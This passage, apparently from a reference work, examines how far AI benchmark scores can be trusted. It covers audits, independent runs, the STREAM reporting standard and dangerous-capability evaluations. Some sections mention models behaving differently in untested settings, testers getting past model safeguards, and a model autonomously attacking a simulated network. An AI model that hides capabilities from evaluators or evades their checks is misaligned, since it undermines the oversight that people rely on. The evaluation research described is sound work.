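NIST's AI Technology Evaluation protects its questions more simply, by having developers submit their models to NIST. Anybody who accepts the rules can enter, and NIST tests models in the order they arrive. The *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) also invites organisations to supply datasets that nobody else can access. In return, NIST measures how well leading models do on the supplier's task. NIST treats both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

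A developer has to trust NIST with its model, which may keep some of the largest companies away. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, NIST posts the results of every submitted system with the name of the organisation that entered it, so a developer can't hide a bad score, though it could still choose not to enter. NIST plans to grow from a handful of tests to hundreds.

The programme began with three tests of how well a model interprets images. As of August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* gave scores for only one model, an unnamed open-source example. Lower scores are better on all three measures.

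| Task | Trials | Measure | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the state of a quantum dot, a tiny device that traps electrons | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Judge whether software has identified genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
| Spot a public safety emergency in three video frames | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

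The example model's genetics score is odd because it is worse than chance. NIST averages the rates of false alarms and misses. A model that always answered yes would have rates of 100% and 0%, for an average of 0.5, and coin flips would also average 0.5. With 10,000 trials, the example model's higher error can't be bad luck. Perhaps it consistently misreads the images, or the instructions or labels are reversed. If NIST published a few items, a geneticist could probably find out which in an afternoon.

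The quantum dot score shows how much a published test design helps. The model has to give a probability for each of three possible states. A model that learned nothing from the image and gave each state a probability of one third would have squared errors of 4/9, 1/9 and 1/9, assuming that experts always labelled one state as certain. The average of those errors is 0.22, which is better than the example model's 0.27. If NIST adds the errors up instead, guessing scores 0.67 and the example model did quite well. NIST publishes a plan for each test, so readers can look up how it calculates the score without seeing any of the images.

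### What each arrangement protects against

| Arrangement | Leaked questions | Swapped model | Wrong answer keys | Selective publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's semi-private set | Providers promise not to keep the tasks | Trust the provider | Trust ARC Prize; anyone can check the public tasks | ARC Prize promises to publish within 30 days of release |
| Published fingerprint | No protection | No protection | Anyone can check, once the owner reveals the items | Exposes changed items, but not unreported tests |
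| Sealed exam (proposed) | Good protection until the exam; closed models' providers see the questions during it | Good protection for open-weight models only | Anyone can check afterwards | Each developer commits to one version |
| PeerBench (prototype) | Partial, since tests stay in use for a while | Trust the provider | Reviewers check a sample; anyone can check after retirement | Contributors commit to tests in advance |
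| Secure enclave | Strong, if the parties can inspect all the code and the chip's secrets are safe | Doesn't show that customers get the same model | No protection | No protection; the parties decide who gets the result |
| NIST's blind-data tests | Strong, if NIST keeps the data safe | NIST tests what the developer submits, which may differ from what customers get | Trust NIST and the data supplier | NIST posts every result with a name |

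The enclave offers the strongest technical protection against leaks, but it does not correct wrong answer keys. If the lease company ran its benchmark in a flawless enclave, the attestation would prove that the agreed software had marked 31 December wrong, as the company's answer key required. The test would also still consist of one-page leases, even if the company claimed that it covered tenancy agreements in general.

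Someone competent has to read the questions, but the owner can arrange this without publishing them. The two tenancy lawyers could sign a confidentiality agreement and audit 30 random items on paper in the company's office. They would see only 15% of the test, and no AI provider would see any of it. The company could then publish the lawyers' names, who paid them and how many faults they found. To provide stronger assurance that it hadn't steered them towards its best questions, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole test beforehand and let a public random draw choose the 30 items.

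## Deciding whether a benchmark counts as established

Suppose the lease benchmark is now two years old. Nine developers quote scores on it and two law firms have used it to choose software, but nobody outside the company has checked its answer key. Some people would call the benchmark established because so many parties run and cite it. Others would call it established only after qualified people had looked for faults in it and found few.

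### The case for use and the case for audit

When many groups run a benchmark, there are more results to compare with a new score, and people using different computers find different faults. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI leaves out 16 that don't run reliably. The benchmark's developers have since fixed many such problems, and Anthropic has used all 500 tasks for its later releases. If only one group had run the benchmark, most of those faults would probably still be there.

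Wide use is also some evidence that a benchmark is informative, since a lab presumably wouldn't keep paying to run a test it learned nothing from. Epoch AI considers wide use when choosing which outside results to show on its benchmarking site. It favours tests of economically valuable work that are "rigorously evaluated, widely referred to by practitioners and researchers" and too expensive for it to run itself.

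But a lab may also run a test because its rivals quoted it or customers recognise the name. The European Commission warns that using benchmarks to promote AI to customers may discourage thorough self-criticism. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) rated 24 benchmarks for quality from 0 to 15. MMLU, one of the most widely used, came last with 5.5, while the science test GPQA got 11.0. Developers reported scores on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

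An audit can catch errors that remain after years of use, as happened with GSM8K and MMLU. A new or private test can pass one in its first month, because an audit doesn't depend on the test's popularity. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* argues that faulty items do damage beyond leaderboards, because developers use scores to decide which research to fund and which models to release. Faulty answer keys also distort other measurements. When Princeton researchers removed the known grading errors from τ-bench, a customer service test, almost every model looked better at predicting its own failures, because the errors had made models that were confident and right count as overconfident.

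A claim that a benchmark "passed an audit" is worth little until the reader knows what the auditors did, because audits can check very different things. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) audits benchmarks using models' scores, measuring among other things how sharply each test separates models beyond noise. This takes little work once many models have taken a test, but it can't reveal an error in the answer key that makes every model lose the same point. Two lawyers who solve the lease items without seeing the key would catch that error, but they wouldn't learn whether a model with a high score gives good advice.

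### SWE-bench Verified passed both tests

In mid-2025 SWE-bench Verified looked established by either standard, since almost every leading AI developer quoted it and 93 software developers had validated it. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 nevertheless found faults in at least 16% of the benchmark.

The earlier reviewers read the tasks but apparently didn't have to solve them from the description alone. A reviewer who reads a bug report next to its tests can easily miss that a correct fix might use a different function name from the one in the tests. The 2026 auditors could also start from the problems o3 kept failing, while no model in 2024 was strong enough to produce a useful list like that.

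Widespread use of a benchmark can't replace an audit, but such use supplies much of the evidence for a good one. Audits also go out of date, because the same faults distort results more as models get stronger.

Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", but neither its page on the benchmark nor the FAQ for its benchmarking site defines the label. Readers can't tell whether it refers to wrong tests, contamination or both, how bad the problem had to be, or what would remove the label. It is a reasonable warning from a group that knows the benchmark well, but without a definition nobody can apply it consistently to other benchmarks.

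### Evidence that a test measures the right thing

Correct answer keys are not enough to make a benchmark a good measure of the ability in its name. Evidence of construct validity comes in several kinds, which Bean and colleagues take mostly from psychological testing. For the lease benchmark they might look like this:

| Kind of evidence | What the lease company would have to show |
|---|---|
| Content | The items cover deposits, repairs and eviction as well as notice periods |
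| Ecological | The items resemble real cases, with long leases and muddled questions from tenants |
| Predictive | Models with higher scores later give real tenants fewer wrong dates |
| Convergent | Models that do well also do well on other tests of tenancy law |
| Discriminant | Scores track other tenancy tests more closely than they track, say, algebra tests |

Convergent evidence is the easiest to get and probably the least informative, because strong models tend to do well at almost everything. The lease test might correlate with another tenancy test only because both depend on general ability. The comparison with algebra helps rule that out. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

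In November 2025, Bean and colleagues published the largest count of how often benchmark papers include such evidence. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used an AI model to narrow these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445.

| What the paper did | Share of 445 papers |
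|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presented some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others like it | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Drew at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The 53.4% figure is generous, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured what users want. Of the definitions that papers gave, 47.8% were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". The counts are also approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

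Taking questions from a convenient source can unintentionally narrow what a benchmark tests. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is poor evidence of how it handles larger numbers.

In March 2026 METR published a much more direct check on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 repairs that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 faults. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a repair, and asked them to judge each one as they would in their normal work.

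Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the rate was on average 24 points below the model's benchmark score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that had passed the tests.

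METR treats the 68% as exact, although it comes from only 47 repairs. The Wilson interval is 54% to 80%. Based on METR's averages, the gap would be about 15 points at the lower end and 29 at the upper end, so the finding holds, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Some of the rejected repairs didn't fix the fault or broke other code, which means the benchmark's tests were too lax. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. These rejections count against a claim that the model saves maintainers work, but not against a claim that it can fix the fault.

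Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise a rejected repair, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. METR also found signs that acceptance was improving more slowly than benchmark scores, by about 10 points a year. That result is weak, and it was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best of their time.

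The maintainers also looked at repairs that had failed the tests for 27 faults, and would have accepted a repair for only one fault. This is still compatible with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject good repairs. One in 27 is consistent with a true rate of up to 18%, and maintainers who turn down a third of the human repairs that had already been accepted will also turn down many good AI repairs.

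### What the published criteria ask for

*BetterBench* was the first systematic attempt to grade AI benchmarks. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues interviewed more than 20 people who build, use or regulate AI, and chose 46 criteria. At least two of the researchers scored each of 24 benchmarks, giving 15 points for meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for only mentioning it and 0 otherwise. The benchmarks averaged 10.7 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 9.7 for maintenance, but only 6.1 for implementation, which covers code, data and reproducibility. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their first results, and another four had one for only some of those results. Fourteen reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty.

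These findings are two years old, and the scores need careful reading. Every criterion has the same weight, so listing a contact person counts as much as defining the tested ability. None of the design or implementation criteria explicitly requires an independent check of the answer key. The researchers leave construct validity to experts in each subject and say the framework is meant for public benchmarks. A private test would lose points for withholding its data, even if there were a good reason to.

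Two newer documents are for people who run tests. NIST published a draft of its voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It doesn't appear to have issued a final version. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance that still links to the draft. That guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and it doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results.

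| Subject | *BetterBench* | NIST draft | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: purpose | Define the ability and explain how the tasks reflect it | Define the objective of the evaluation | Define the ability, what the test excludes and any separate parts |
| Test: suitability | Involve experts; give human and random scores | Choose benchmarks that meet the objective | Inspect items where possible; check difficulty, saturation and contamination |
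| Run: setup | Supply working code and a script to reproduce results | Design the protocol and document its settings | Label versions; tune prompts on different items from those in the final test |
| Run: repetition | Report uncertainty or statistical significance | Treat trials per item as a setting, weighed against cost | Run several trials per item, as the budget allows |
| Run: faults | Keep a feedback channel; check the code yearly | Debug the evaluation | Read transcripts; investigate large differences from published scores |
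| Report | Explain limitations and how to use the score | Share details and data; qualify the claims | Keep full logs; report uncertainty |
| Minimum number of independent runs | None | None that Princeton's comment mentions | None |

The NIST column follows the Princeton researchers' comment, which discusses each practice in the draft in turn. The researchers want NIST to require repeated runs, but the same evaluator would do them all, so they wouldn't provide an independent check.

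The network's advice on tuning is the most specific of the three. It says an evaluator should set aside 20–30% of the items for the final score and adjust prompts and settings only on the others. If the lease company tried 50 prompts on all 200 questions and reported the best score, it would make the same error as a developer that tests 50 versions of a model and reports the best result. Keeping back 40–60 questions avoids this error, but a final score based on so few questions has a margin of error of 10–12 points.

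The network also advises evaluators to check that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's and to investigate any large difference. This is a sensible way to find a faulty server, but it could make scores look better confirmed than they are. Evaluators will look for bugs mainly when scores disagree, as the three institutes did with GSM8K, so some agreement between labs will result from selective debugging. It would help if evaluators also published the score they got before debugging.

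Requiring even two independent runs would currently exclude nearly every published result. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The collection depends on what contributors submit, so some second scores may be missing, and it includes many models that few people care about. The 98.2% figure would probably be lower for leading models, but it would have to fall a long way before two independent scores became normal.

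Disagreements between scores are also hard to explain. Epoch AI ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond and got an average of 55%, with a margin of three points. Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch AI thinks the settings differed, but says that people who report scores often leave out the prompt and temperature. In *Evaluation Cards*, 96.5% of the scores lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run.

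### What educational testing and measurement laboratories do

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish, apply validity to a particular interpretation and use of test scores. So SWE-bench Verified could have been good enough for ranking models in 2024 and still have been poor evidence that maintainers would accept the models' code.

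In materials testing, ASTM International's E691 practice for studies between laboratories requires acceptable results from at least six laboratories for a statement of a method's precision. The laboratories all follow the same written procedure on samples of the same materials, so the study can separate variation within a laboratory from variation between laboratories.

Three laboratories are too few to measure how much scores vary between laboratories. Before debugging, the GSM8K scores from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If such scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 1.8 to 21 points. With six laboratories and the same spread, the interval would be 2.1 to 8.3 points. AI evaluators may need more than six laboratories, since they often write their own harnesses instead of following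 a common procedure.

### A graded scale

The scale below is this reference's synthesis, and no standards body has adopted it. Each grade applies to one version of a benchmark and one kind of claim. Each grade also requires meeting the conditions for all the grades above it in the table.

| Grade | Conditions | Reasons to demote |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Somebody has published a score | |
| Provisional | The owner has published what the test measures, how it chose and scores the items, who paid and who can see the answers. Scores have a margin of error. | The owner hid a financial interest, or changed the items or harness without saying so |
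| Corroborated | Two groups independent of the developer have run the same model on harnesses they wrote separately. Their scores agree within the margin of error, or they have explained the gap. People who didn't write the items have solved a random sample without seeing the key, and the upper limit on the error rate is below 10%. | New independent scores differ and nobody can explain why; an audit finds more than 10% of items faulty; a developer has trained on the items |
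| Established | Somebody has compared scores with performance in the real work that the claim is about, and found that they agree reasonably well. An audit from the past year puts the upper limit on errors below 5%. A named maintainer publishes corrections. Leading models still differ by more than chance. | The audit is out of date; leading models all score about the same; the owner has stopped correcting errors |

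A clean random sample of 30 items is enough for the 10% limit, and one of 60 is enough for the 5% limit. The table omits the number of users because wide use helps a benchmark only if it produces independent runs, corrections or comparisons with real work.

By these conditions, SWE-bench Verified was never more than provisional, because its reviewers read the tasks instead of solving them. Someone who accepted their review anyway might have rated the benchmark corroborated in 2025, but would have had to lower that rating when OpenAI published its audit. METR's study would also have kept the benchmark out of the top grade for the claim that models can do work a maintainer would accept.

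DualChem is a recent private test of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI developed it with NIST's AI centre and released it in October 2026. Experts chose the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and Scale AI ran about 30 models. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. With 600 questions, the margin of error on that score is under four points, so chance is only a minor concern.

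All 30 DualChem results come from the company that made the test, which also sells training data to AI developers, so the benchmark is provisional at best. Scale AI's head of policy told FedScoop that keeping the data hidden lets people trust the results. Hiding the data makes memorisation less likely, but it doesn't show that the answer key is right or that the score predicts how much a novice could learn from a model. NIST's centre could help by running the models on its own harness, though someone who didn't help write the questions should audit them.

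The scale's thresholds are matters of judgement. Two groups can confirm that a score isn't a fluke, but they can't measure how much laboratories usually differ, and if they share mistakes, their two runs may count for little more than one. The requirement to solve items without seeing the answer key is based on known faults in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, so the low grades of those two benchmarks are no evidence that the scale works. A fair test would be to grade a set of new benchmarks now and compare the grades with the faults people find over the next two years.

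The scale also favours benchmark owners with money, because careful audits of difficult items are expensive. A small university group could write an excellent test that is never rated above provisional.

The most serious problem is that finding auditors, waiting for independent runs and comparing scores with real work can easily take a year or more, and by then the leading models may have saturated the test. It is hard to name an AI benchmark that meets every condition for the top grade today. If that remains true, people will have to base most decisions on provisional or corroborated benchmarks, and "established" will mainly describe benchmarks that no longer distinguish the best models.

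## Setting the weight of a result in a claim about capability or safety

The housing charity can't wait a year or two for the lease benchmark to become established. It has one score, 82%, and has to decide how strongly that score supports a claim such as "the model would make no more mistakes than the charity's volunteers."

Suppose the charity thought, before seeing the score, that a new model had a 20% chance of being good enough. Out of 100 such models, 20 would be good enough and 80 would be inadequate. If 90% of the good ones (18 models) and 10% of the inadequate ones (eight models) would score 82% or more, then 18 of the 26 models with such a score are good enough, and the charity should raise its estimate to 69%. If 30% of the inadequate models would score that high, there would be 24 of them instead of eight, and the estimate would be 18 in 42, or 43%.

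All these numbers are made up to illustrate the method. The weight of a result is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The ratio is 90% divided by 10%, or 9, in the first case and 3 in the second. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it, so odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4 in the first case and 3 to 4 in the second. If the ratio is 1, even a high score is no evidence for the claim.

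Two people can agree about the weight of a result and still disagree about the claim. If the likelihood ratio is 9, someone who gave the claim a 5% probability before seeing the result should end at 32%, and someone who started at 50% should end at 90%.

### Estimating the false-positive rate

The 10% and 30% are false-positive rates, the chance that a model would get the score even though the claim about it is false. An inadequate model could reach 82% on the lease test in several ways, and each of the earlier checks addresses at least one of them. The chances in this table are also invented.

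| How an inadequate model could reach 82% | Chance | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Luck with the choice of questions | 5% | More questions |
| Training on the same or similar questions | 10% | New questions written after the training data ends |
| A harness that gives credit for wrong answers | 10% | A blind audit, or a second harness |
| The company picked the best of many versions | 10% | A commitment to one version before the test |

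If the four are independent, an inadequate model has a 31% chance of reaching 82% through at least one of them. New questions and a proper audit might remove the second and third, which would cut the false-positive rate to about 15% and raise the charity's estimate from 42% to 61%.

When a test is new, rarely run or private, the charity can't do some of these checks, so it has to leave the risks those checks cover in the total. It shouldn't then subtract anything extra because the test is private.

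Nobody has measured false-positive rates for most benchmarks, but METR's study of SWE-bench Verified allows a rough estimate for single repairs. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 repairs pass the tests. Maintainers would accept about half of them, or 30. They would also accept one or two of the 40 that fail, based on METR's finding of one in 27. About 95% of the acceptable repairs pass the tests, as do 44% of the unacceptable ones. The likelihood ratio is about 2, so a pass roughly doubles the odds that a maintainer would accept the repair.

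The weight of a result also depends on what the company would have announced if the test had gone badly. Suppose it could have quoted any of ten unrelated benchmarks, each with a false-positive rate of 10%. An inadequate model then has a 65% chance of doing well on at least one, which the company will quote. A good model is almost certain to do well on at least one too, so the company is only about 1.5 times as likely to have a good result to quote if the model is good than if it is inadequate. The charity's estimate should therefore rise only from 20% to 28%.

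The ratios from two results can be multiplied only if the results' errors are independent. High scores on two unrelated tests, each with a ratio of 9, would raise the charity's estimate to 95%. A second run of the same test adds much less. If a flaw shared by both runs, such as a lax harness, causes eight of the ten percentage points of false positives, the second high score raises the estimate only from 69% to about 72%.

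### Why a success counts for more than a failure

One verified success can show that a model has a capability, because a model without it would almost never succeed. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the prompt badly, left out a tool or set the budget too low.

The table starts from the same 20% chance that a model has an ability and gives the updated chance after the model passes or fails a test. The pass rates are illustrative.

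| Test | Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Chance of ability after a pass | Chance of ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run test | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Same test, weak prompts and tools | 40% | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| Very hard test | 40% | 1% | 91% | 13% |
| Very easy test | 98% | 50% | 33% | 1% |

Failing a well-run test nearly rules out the ability, but failing a test run with weak prompts and tools only lowers the estimated chance that the model has the ability from 20% to 14%. A very hard test is good for showing that a model has an ability but poor for showing that it doesn't. The reverse is true of an easy test, since a capable model should hardly ever fail it.

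In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a network with industrial equipment. The model couldn't complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the part with ordinary computers. The caution proved justified in May, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

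A token limit can also cause a model to fail. For its shorter cybersecurity tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare scores over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks under the limit, and without the limit it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

Even good testers can miss a capability by chance. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts with it is almost certain to succeed at least once.

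A claim that a model is too weak to help someone build a weapon usually rests on a low score, so it needs evidence that the testers tried hard to get a high one. Developers have less reason to try hard on a weapons test than on a mathematics test, because a score lowered by a poor harness makes their product look safer instead of losing them a good headline.

The consequences of a fault in the test also depend on whether the claim is about capability or safety. Wrong answer keys and failed server requests lower the score, which understates a model's ability in mathematics but gives false reassurance in a weapons test. Contamination and lax marking raise the score, so in a weapons test they cause false alarms. These may delay a product but are less dangerous than missing a real threat.

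Some claims are about how a model behaves, such as a developer's claim that its model never leaks customers' data. One verified leak refutes such a claim, but no number of clean runs can prove it. After 300 clean runs, the rate of leaks could still be as high as 1%, and a service that handles 10,000 similar requests a day might then leak data 100 times a day.

### What a report on dangerous capabilities should disclose

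Developers usually publish the results of tests for weapons-related abilities in a model report, or system card, released with the model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for what such a report should disclose about benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. A reviewer gives the report one point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria.

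| Part of the report | What STREAM requires | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The kind of attacker, the ability of concern, a sample question, and any scores that would rule the ability in or out | Whether the score bears on the safety claim |
| Test | The number of questions, who wrote and checked the answer key, and how graders worked | How often the marking is wrong |
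| Elicitation (getting the model to do its best) | The exact version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and budget | How likely a capable model was to fail |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | How much depends on luck or setup |
| Comparison | How people did on the test, and who they were, or why there is no human comparison | Whether the score is high or low |
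| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have disproved it, forecasts, time allowed for review, and notable disagreements | Whether the developer chose the interpretation to fit the score |

McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a threshold. Laboratory novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test about fixing failed experiments. The test is easier than helping somebody in a real laboratory. The evaluators register in advance that a model score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level ability. A higher score would be only weak evidence of that ability and would lead to more tests. This matches the last row of the table of pass rates.

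In another invented example in STREAM, a model averages 47.3% with the standard setup and 63.7% with additional scaffolding, a larger budget and the best of five answers. If the 60% threshold applied to that test, whether the developer could rule out the ability would depend on the setup. A report that gave only the 47.3% would leave out the most important result.

A model may score badly because its safeguards make it refuse to answer, and an attacker may find a way around the refusals. STREAM therefore requires developers to report which safeguards were active and whether the testers tried to get past them. But removing the safeguards doesn't always give the highest score. In two chemical and biological tests that OpenAI reported, the model scored better with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the extra training that removed them also damaged its abilities.

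Developers sometimes change a public test, too. For its report on o3, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory procedures, into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. That seems reasonable, but a low score on the harder version is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, and readers can't compare it with scores on the original unless the report explains the change.

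Tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon are often secret because a good question and its answer may contain information that would help with that. A full account of how the testers got past the model's safeguards would also help attackers do the same. STREAM lets developers black out parts of a sample question. Developers can also leave other sensitive details out of the report if they give those details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report.

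The value of such a statement depends on what the independent party did. If an institute only confirms that it received the prompts, readers learn little about their quality. If it spent two weeks trying to get a higher score and failed, a low score is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings as well as the ability to send prompts and read answers, partly because a model can behave differently in settings the evaluators didn't test. They liken most current outside testing to asking a machine whether it is safe. The comparison is unfair to tests in which a model has to break into a computer network, but they are right that a model that fails in one setting may still succeed in another.

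STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed. A developer can also get full credit for some criteria by explaining why it didn't do something, such as test the model under other conditions. A high STREAM score therefore means that readers have the information they need to judge the evidence, which may still be poor.

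### GPT-6 Astra's two solutions to Erdős problems

The main evidence that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős is two computer-checked proofs, which can be checked again without rerunning Astra. This result therefore deserves more weight than usual for a benchmark that, in September 2026, was new and had been run only by Epoch AI.

The main risk is that a problem was mistranslated into Lean, so the computer checked a proof of the wrong statement. Google's Formal Conjectures project had translated 50 of the problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an AI system translated the other 18, and that Epoch AI, which isn't expert in Lean, is looking for more reviewers. The statements are public, so a mathematician who knows Lean can compare them with what Erdős asked. Bugs in Lean are possible but much less likely to matter. Astra can't have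 memorised the answers, since nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems in August 2026.

The 66 failures carry much less weight. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and every failed attempt used up its budget. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts at the problems, with larger budgets and varied setups:

| Problem | Solved in the official run? | Successful attempts overall | Cost of each solution |
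|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Yes | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | No | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | No | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved both of the officially solved problems every time, so those two successes were not luck. The four solutions to the other three problems each cost more than $300, so the limit probably explains at least some of the official failures. Astra solved none of the remaining 63 problems, despite 172 attempts at most of them.

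Writing a proof in Lean can also take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof was 18 pages and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines were for a known result that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model could therefore find the right argument but score zero because it couldn't write the proof in Lean.

The official score of 3% is also a poor estimate of how often AI can solve important open problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the 68 problems because he considered them significant and difficult, not as a random sample. He estimated that AI had already solved about three to five Erdős problems of this quality, which he couldn't include because they were no longer open.

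Epoch AI suggests that if a later model fails a problem that an earlier model solved, the later model is presumably weaker at mathematics. That inference is sensible for problem 74, which Astra solved in all six attempts. It doesn't work for problem 548, which an equally good model would usually fail. Astra solved that problem once in three attempts, using more than the official budget.

### An AI attack on a simulated company network

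AISI's The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

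The earlier version completed 3 of 10 attempts (95% interval 11% to 60%) and the newer one 6 of 10 (31% to 83%). This is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would split their nine completions at least this unevenly 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The newer version's three completions of Cooling Tower strengthen the evidence slightly. If the earlier version also had ten attempts at that attack, the combined results are 3 of 20 and 9 of 20, and equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

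A single success is still enough to show that the model can complete all 32 steps in this setting, because a model without the necessary skills would be very unlikely to do so by luck. The result would be misleading if the simulation contained a mistake, such as a password left where the model could read it. A second evaluator could help to rule that out. AISI didn't build the model, so it had less reason than Anthropic to overlook such a mistake.

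In AISI's test, the testers told Mythos Preview to attack a network and gave it access. Nobody defended the network, it lacked security tools that companies often have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it has access. AISI can't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

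The exact success rate matters less to somebody who runs a small, poorly defended network than to a buyer. At a rate of 30%, an attacker with five independent attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success. Even at 11%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is 44%. The advice to install updates and restrict access is the same whether or not the newer version was really better.

AISI's claim that models are improving quickly rests on broader evidence. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results on a different set of software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. This agreement adds weight to the claim because a different group wrote and ran the tasks. But both groups measure difficulty by how long people take, and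 each has few very long tasks, so their estimates could share some errors.

### Claude's 26% of Anthropic's research

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic said Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any of the work it measured.

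Anthropic based the figure on internal records, including Slack messages, and its own models made the ratings, according to its post on the measurement. Outsiders can't read the records or repeat the ratings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so direct evidence has to come from inside companies. This is a good reason to publish internal figures, but it doesn't make them easier to check.

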